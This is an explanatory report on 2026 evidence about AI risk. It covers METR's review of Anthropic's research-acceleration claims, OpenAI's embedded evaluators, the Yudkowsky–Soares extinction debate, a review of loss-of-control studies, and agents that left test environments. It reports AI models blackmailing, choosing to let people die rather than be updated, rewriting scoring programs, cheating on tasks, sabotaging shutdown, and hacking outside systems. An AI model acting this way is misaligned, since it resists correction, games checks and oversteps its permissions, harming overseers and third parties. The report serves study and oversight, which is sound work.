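The journalist Ken Klippenstein thinks the agencies' assessment deserves more trust than the AI companies do. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), he writes that the agencies "echo none of the hysterics dominating the news" and see AI as magnifying existing threats. He quotes three sentences from the assessment and calls them the "sum total" of what it contains on AI's dangers. He found nothing in it about extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising.

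The passages Klippenstein quotes support what he says about extinction. But in one of them the agencies call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and in another they want careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Klippenstein treats these statements as evidence that the agencies are unworried. The statements are mild and may refer mainly to weapons, but they concern the same subject as the warnings about loss of control.

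AI also takes up more of the document than three sentences suggest. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes it as a major subtheme, covering AI's use in combat and in economic competition. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the assessment as treating AI chiefly as a contest with China. Klippenstein has better evidence from other papers that officials see AI as a magnifier: a Homeland Security assessment from autumn 2024, and a RAND study which held that AI could cause chaos without being superintelligent. The RAND passage he quotes is about what existing AI can do, and it doesn't rule out something worse later.

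The agencies' silence about extinction is poor evidence that they considered the danger and dismissed it. They left no sign of having done so, such as a stated judgment, a level of confidence or a dissent. The assessment also leaves out disinformation, as Defense One points out, though Homeland Security had put it first among AI's dangers in 2024. The agencies are unlikely to have stopped believing that disinformation is a danger.

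Policy may have shaped what the assessment covered. Gabbard (2026) told the senators that it followed the priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. The administration presents AI as a race that America has to win, and a passage on losing control of American systems would have fit poorly with that message. But Gabbard was describing how the agencies organized the document, and her statement does not show that anyone removed a warning.

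The assessment's narrow remit explains more. It covers threats over the coming year, according to Wang (2026) in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, and the agencies mostly watch foreign governments and armed groups. The most capable models belong to American companies, so an accident with one of them would not be a foreign threat, and most forecasts at the time did not expect one within twelve months. A proposed amendment published in June by the House Rules Committee (2026) called for the government to describe AI systems' capabilities, including "model autonomy" and "strategic deception", and to use the results to guide intelligence collection. Its sponsor evidently thought the agencies were not paying enough attention to these capabilities.

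The agencies finished the assessment before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so it could not have reflected the warnings that Hubinger and Christiano gave in September, the month Klippenstein wrote about it. Researchers had, however, been talking publicly about extinction since at least 2023. Drafts of the assessment, or the instructions its writers received, might show whether anyone proposed a passage on loss of control and why it did not appear. Prados had such drafts for the CIA's white paper on Iraq, but only years after the invasion.

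## How an outside evaluator checked Anthropic's claims about AI speeding up its research

The drafts of the US threat assessment are still secret, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read both the public and private versions of one of its risk reports. METR then published its opinion of the differences between the two versions on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

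Faster research could cause harm indirectly, by leaving developers less time to learn what a new model can do and to build safeguards. That time could keep shrinking if each model also helps to build the next one sooner. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where experts called increasingly automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". The experts disagreed about how likely this was, and some people see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the process could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

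AISI tests AI models itself, so it can measure how fast their hacking skills are growing. Outsiders have a harder time measuring the speed of Anthropic's research because the best evidence is in the company's own records.

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument that May and agreed with the conclusion, but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this".

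Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It added that its own earlier research had shown that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger gap was that Anthropic had not considered the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

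METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. If METR had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also says that Anthropic's report depended substantially on material the public could not see, including the survey and internal tests of research skill.

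Others had tried to estimate the speed-up from the figures Anthropic did publish. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that the company seemed to be claiming a fourfold gain in productivity without making clear what that meant or how it had run the survey. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and nobody else had checked the mathematics.

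Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites benchmark results. In one benchmark, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. This shows that models can do more research tasks than before, but it doesn't show how much sooner Anthropic will finish its next model with their help.

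### What Anthropic wrote in public and in private

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering February to July. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day. Its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products. The company said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

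The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private text added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, using the private report's figures. It thought that saying the factor was about two would have been more informative than saying it was below two.

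The difference mattered because a doubling was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR, as quoted by Chan and Huamani, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public sentence may still have been literally true, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it left out the company's doubt, much as the CIA's white paper on Iraq had left out the agencies' disagreements. In Anthropic's case, an outsider described the omission within three months.

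### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, together with its review of the August report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and included around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

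Anthropic invited METR in and showed it benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount and AI use, and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each internal model had become available to most employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. According to Brinsa, this was more than METR had expected to see. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it studied the company's measurements of them.

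METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, and readers know about it only because METR disclosed it.

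### How the estimate works

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or another model can grade. The team was not unanimous, and the published figures vary considerably.

| How METR measured the pace | Compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
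| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, drawing on redacted evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The index, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, using the same kind of method as CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5. This method can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided other models were tested on both sets. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they rose by *a* points a year before that date and *b* points a year after, the acceleration is *b*/*a*.

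That ratio depends on what counts as an equal step. The simplest version of the formula measures ability by the odds of success, so a rise from 98 to 99 percent on a test counts for as much as a rise from 50 to 67 percent, because both double the odds. Whether these are equal amounts of progress is partly a matter of definition, and a different assumption about how hard the tasks are would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. METR could therefore get ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 from the same data, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. A few faulty questions can also change a model's score a lot near the top of a test, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

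The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or tests, which can also matter. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic based its score for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that all the values on Anthropic's chart moved slightly.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic might have understated its models' earlier scores, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would instead be a reason to doubt the lower figure.

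Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise the old rate of progress. The internal models continued the steeper trend. An outsider who waited for releases would have had a weaker case, and later.

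Every published estimate is above one, so readers can reasonably conclude from these figures alone that Anthropic has sped up. But they have little basis for choosing 2 over 1.4, because most of the evidence that would help them choose is redacted.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI capability scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI speeding up the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique like this can raise scores quickly whether people or machines do the research.

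METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed heavily to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times (two to the power of 0.8).

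METR called the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff also voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is consistent with its criticism of the survey in May.

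A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a doubling of progress sound incompatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true. Models improve because of better methods and because of more computing power. Suppose each had contributed half of the earlier growth. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

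½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so improving methods three times as fast with the same computing power would take nine times the labor. Cotra considers speedups of two to three times, which would take four to nine times the labor. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each new one takes more work.

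Cotra notes that the calculated gain of tenfold agrees well with the staff's estimate of twelvefold. The agreement is weak support, because the staff gave their estimate by clicking on emoji and the calculation relies on a chain of rough assumptions. But the calculation does answer the objection that a twelvefold gain should have led to twelvefold progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text. She says Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

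METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside critics cannot tell which ones METR might have underestimated.

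### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

According to Cotra's summary, the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold with two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

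METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgments are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold by the time METR published.

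There is a case for more caution about what Anthropic had already observed. METR compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that Anthropic may have been relatively slow for part of that time. Under the policy, the baseline should be the fastest sustained rate, and the same progress would be a smaller multiple of a faster baseline.

Anthropic's position changed within days. Early in November the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it filed another amendment, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, saying it had determined that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on how fast its work was advancing overall and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models. A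 document dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that the filing and the document can both be true, since the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

The November filing therefore left open whether the July models had already crossed the threshold, though the private August report had called a more than twofold speed-up plausible. A claim that a threshold has been met is also harder to check afterwards when it is based on models the company expects. If Anthropic slows down, as Amodei had urged the whole industry to do, those models may arrive late, and nobody will know whether the expectation was right.

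Anthropic's financial interest could lead it to either overstate or understate how much AI speeds up its research, because faster research might please investors but alarm regulators and the public. Suspicion of the company's motives is therefore a poor guide to whether its figures are too high or too low.

Lifland and colleagues, who write scenarios about the future of AI, call METR's report the biggest single reason they now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they later inferred from METR's figures. Forecasts that changed because of METR's report do not independently confirm it, and the forecasters could not see the redacted evidence either.

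Tests of public models can partly check Anthropic's claims. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's evidence from such models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that skills relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Other evaluators can also test public models, but those tests don't show what Anthropic is using internally.

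### An inspection by consent

METR's work resembled a weapons inspection in some ways. Outsiders went to where the evidence was, questioned the people involved, compared public statements with private records and reported a disagreement. But METR was there because Anthropic had agreed to it, while a Security Council resolution had sent the inspectors back to Iraq. METR had no right to arrive unannounced or demand a document, and Anthropic could end a line of inquiry, as it did with the question about computing power. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's own oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, had the authority to request a review of the August report but had not done so.

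The larger difference was in what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, though METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures and estimates of how fast the company's methods were improving. When ElBaradei told the Security Council that the Niger documents were forgeries, he could explain how his inspectors knew, whereas METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

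Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up research could worsen the danger the report was about. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served.

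Redaction does not always weaken a report this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions it noted. It examined whether AI agents might operate inside the companies without permission. A study of how quickly a company improves its models is bound to involve more trade secrets.

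Outsiders can judge METR's independence more easily than its evidence. METR said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. It also drew attention to the redactions, and noted that companies might deny it access in future because of such criticism. This is good reason to think that Anthropic did not dictate the findings. Someone who thinks that METR and Anthropic are both inclined to see danger in fast progress would still want to examine the evidence, or have someone with different views examine it. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see the full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee could then read the evidence without publishing it, as the Senate committee read classified intelligence on Iraq.

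### The assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, had argued for such access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally. Such testers also see little of the company's monitoring and procedures.

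On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of two of the agreements show how narrow the assignments are.

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for models that try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, and ask whether training encourages this and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.
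- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the pledge, though he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that the program was voluntary.

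Transluce's task is close to what METR did in May, when it judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported the company's conclusion. Apollo Research's task is more like a search, and a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless readers know where the team could look. Apollo Research therefore made it a condition that it could explain the limits of its access publicly.

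## The claim that future AI could escape human control

Apollo Research's team at OpenAI is looking for early signs of loss of control over AI, a danger that nobody has yet seen in full. The starkest warning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. They think no experiment on today's models could show in advance that such a system was safe. Critics complain that no experiment could disprove their argument.

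### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think tests cannot settle it

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, not by writing its motives line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can only shape the model's outward behavior, and that many different motives would produce the same helpful behavior. They compare training to evolution, which favored humans who passed on their genes but left them with other desires, and people later invented birth control. They expect a trained AI to have preferences that nobody intended and that match human interests only in familiar conditions. Once the AI was powerful enough, they argue, humans would die as a side effect of whatever it pursued.

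*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and in the second it could do both. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods must work in the second. They compare this to making a coworker named Bob dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away.

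They consider two ways around this problem. Researchers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, and see what it does. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the AI that researchers are worried about, and a fake weapon differs from a real one that the AI has built and understands. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would depend on an untested theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable.

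Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even a successful theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions but breaks down near the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They accept that engineers with a strong theory sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as some designers of space probes have. They think AI has no such theory, and conclude that governments should not let anyone advance its capabilities further.

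### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that helps train AI systems to do people's jobs, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They therefore have an interest in the answer, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, who have argued the opposite side for many years.

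Barnett and his coauthors ask for a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems, and call one that does not "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Sharing food is consistent with many motives, including that one, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

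They also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in a model directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, and that people raised to believe lending money at interest is immoral usually do believe it. They reject the sharp line between Before and After as well. Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when people can still find and correct faults.

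Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from current models in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail in tests. In a hypothetical scenario devised by Anthropic, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person or let one die rather than accept an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologized when caught and then cheated again. Chatbots have encouraged users' delusions even though the same models describe this as harmful when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares think such behavior is to be expected if AI systems have "alien drives" that usually coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human failings and are rare in these models.

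How much such a list should change anyone's mind depends on which theories it is used to compare:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | theory) / P(evidence | rival theory)

Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the view that it is easy to make AI nice. The list would be surprising if that view were true, so it is strong evidence against the view. But Barnett and colleagues hold a different view, that training leaves faults which developers then find and fix. They would expect such a list about as much as Yudkowsky and Soares would, so it does little to decide between the two sides.

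Barnett and colleagues' criticism is partly inconsistent. They say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about present systems, but they also say it would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens. If the theory did predict that, it would be testable, and the evidence would already count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it doesn't predict this, because developers train models to appear friendly. That answer is coherent, but if misbehavior in unusual situations supports their theory, a lack of it must count against the theory, at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares could make the theory easier to test by saying how rare such misbehavior would have to become before they changed their minds.

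### Hard to check is different from false

Defenders of the warning reply that a claim can be true even if nobody can safely test it. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under 100 tons. The ten-ton trucks that cross it every day do not refute the warning, and nobody wants to test it with a heavier load, but the warning is still definite. The claim that the bridge would hold is just as untested, and so is the claim that developers could keep a superintelligence under control. If being untestable counted against the warnings, it would count against these claims too.

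An engineer can calculate how far a bridge should sag under ten tons, and anyone can measure whether it does. Barnett and colleagues ask for a similar test of the warning about AI. Their objection does little to show that the warning is false, but it is a much stronger argument against near-certainty. Some defenders answer that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody can predict the path of each molecule. That prediction is reliable because the theory of heat has passed many tests, and physicists could largely rule out an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that AI has no theory of that quality. This supports their argument that developers cannot promise safety, but it makes the confidence of their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,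 harder to justify.

A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven and named three questions it leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Researchers can test only some parts of the argument on present models.

| Part of the argument | What it predicts about present models | What could count against it now |
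|---|---|---|
| Training does not reliably produce the intended motives | Models misbehave in unusual situations despite training | Misbehavior becoming rare in new tests that developers had not prepared for |
| Good behavior in tests may be a pretense | Some models behave worse when they think nobody is watching | Similar behavior in both conditions, if researchers can arrange a convincing test |
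| An AI with a real chance to take over would behave differently | Nothing directly | Very little |
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity | Nothing | Very little |

Good results on the first two would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares much, because they expect the change to come later, and bad results would not prove their conclusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the steps that one kind of extinction argument needs. A hazardous process must have serious effects in the world, those effects must spread, attempts to stop them must fail, and then survival and recovery must fail too. Each step needs its own evidence. People live in widely separated places and different circumstances, so an argument that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough to show that nobody would survive it.

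Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route, in which people hand over decisions to AI until they can never take them back. This would require no war or sudden disaster, and no single event would mark when it happened, so it would be even harder to check than the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not. The world's survival to that date would be only modest evidence against the theory, and hardly any against a version that gave no date.

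### What 19 studies of existing models showed

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how good the evidence from existing models is. They defined loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and concentrated on systems that actively resist human oversight. They took eight properties from published accounts of how this could happen and assessed 19 studies of them, looking at three kinds of validity:

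- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a model might seem to know that it is being tested because it remembers the questions from its training data.
- Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of the property.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Three of the researchers independently rated each kind of validity as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 sets of ratings.

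| Property | Meaning | Studies for and against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without direction | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing an unintended goal that worked well in training | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
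| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training scores it | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely or that the claim has been confirmed.

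One study of reward hacking shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the program that scored them, without being trained to do so, and further training did not eliminate this behavior. But it happened less than 1 percent of the time, and after training designed to encourage cheating. The study therefore showed that models can learn this behavior, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

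Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, but in most of those experiments researchers told or strongly encouraged the model to pursue some goal. In the self-preservation experiments, a model might have been playing a role or trying to follow instructions. Palisade Research's 2025 report that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down had a similar problem. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, investigated and found that the models seemed mostly confused about which instruction to follow. Uuk and colleagues cite a warning from other scientists that the field could repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when researchers read too much into apes' use of signs.

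The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. Stricter scoring makes the evidence for most of the properties speculative, while more generous scoring makes agency and strategic deception "highly plausible" and changes the verdict on situational awareness from negative to positive.

All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The institute has more reason to want a strong verdict than a weak one, so the modest result makes the review more credible. The researchers also favored influential studies, which are more likely to report striking results, and still found no property with strong support. They used AI models to help find weaknesses in the studies, but not to assign scores. Readers who disagree with a rating can change it and reapply the published rules.

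The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, the GPT-6 models and everything else released in 2026. Uuk and colleagues warn that weak evidence about older models does not limit what newer ones may do. That is right, but developers may also have fixed some of the older models' faults.

None of the 25 sets of ratings gave a study the top mark for external validity. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to reach that mark for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether a model could copy itself across the internet and evade capture would be to let it try. Uuk and colleagues say this limits how strong the evidence can be, so a lack of strong evidence would not mean that a model lacks the ability. Biologists face a similar limit when they use harmless materials to study whether AI helps novices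 make weapons.

This ceiling matters less for the review's own verdicts than for the conclusion a government would want to draw, which is about what happens outside the laboratory. The review can rate a property "highly plausible" if a study gets the top mark on two of the three kinds of validity and no comparable study contradicts it. One study got two top marks, and it found that models lacked situational awareness. Better experiments could therefore support stronger verdicts without anyone releasing a dangerous system.

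### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, two incidents provided evidence from outside the laboratory. An OpenAI agent left its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three other organizations. Euronews reported on October 14 that the European Commission's AI Office had asked both companies for information (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had voluntarily disclosed documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

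Both companies have said publicly that their agents entered other people's systems. Neither had an obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing, and the Commission took the incidents seriously enough to act. But companies choose what to include in a voluntary disclosure, so these disclosures are weaker evidence of why the agents did this and how close the developers came to missing it.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. She added that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, with some arguing that its exemption for research covers such testing.

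By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. An investigation might provide the records that the voluntary disclosures left out. But a finding on whether the law applied to a company, or whether the company broke it, would not show how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe.

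Britain's AISI has seen related behavior in its own tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took unauthorized actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. Because AISI is a government institute, the evidence that agents exceed their instructions does not come only from their developers.

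People who fear loss of control can fairly say that these agents did something their developers had neither authorized nor prevented. This fits the definition Uuk and colleagues use, at least on a small scale. The review also mentions other researchers' classification, which distinguishes mild, short-lived deviations, severe losses of control, and severe losses that people cannot easily end. The summer's incidents look like deviations, since the companies could investigate and report them afterwards.

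Skeptics can reply that this is how engineers normally make a technology safe. Agents crossed a boundary, people noticed, and developers could strengthen their test environments before using more capable models. An agent in a security test may also break into another system to complete its assigned task, in a way its developers did not foresee. That would be a serious failure of control, but it would not show that the agent wanted to survive or gain power.

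These incidents have the external validity that the laboratory studies lack, because the agents entered real systems. Their construct validity is weaker, because nobody designed them to distinguish a misunderstood task from a hidden goal. They are good evidence for one step in Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, that containment can fail, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could spread widely or prevent people from stopping it. They are also evidence against the assumption that a test environment will reliably hold an agent, which matters for developers who plan to test for dangerous behavior there.

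### Forecasts as a substitute for a test

If nobody can test the final claim, governments might ask people with a record of good predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in late 2022 with a tournament that lasted several months. AI experts and "superforecasters", who had predicted other events unusually well, estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade each other.

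| Estimated risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

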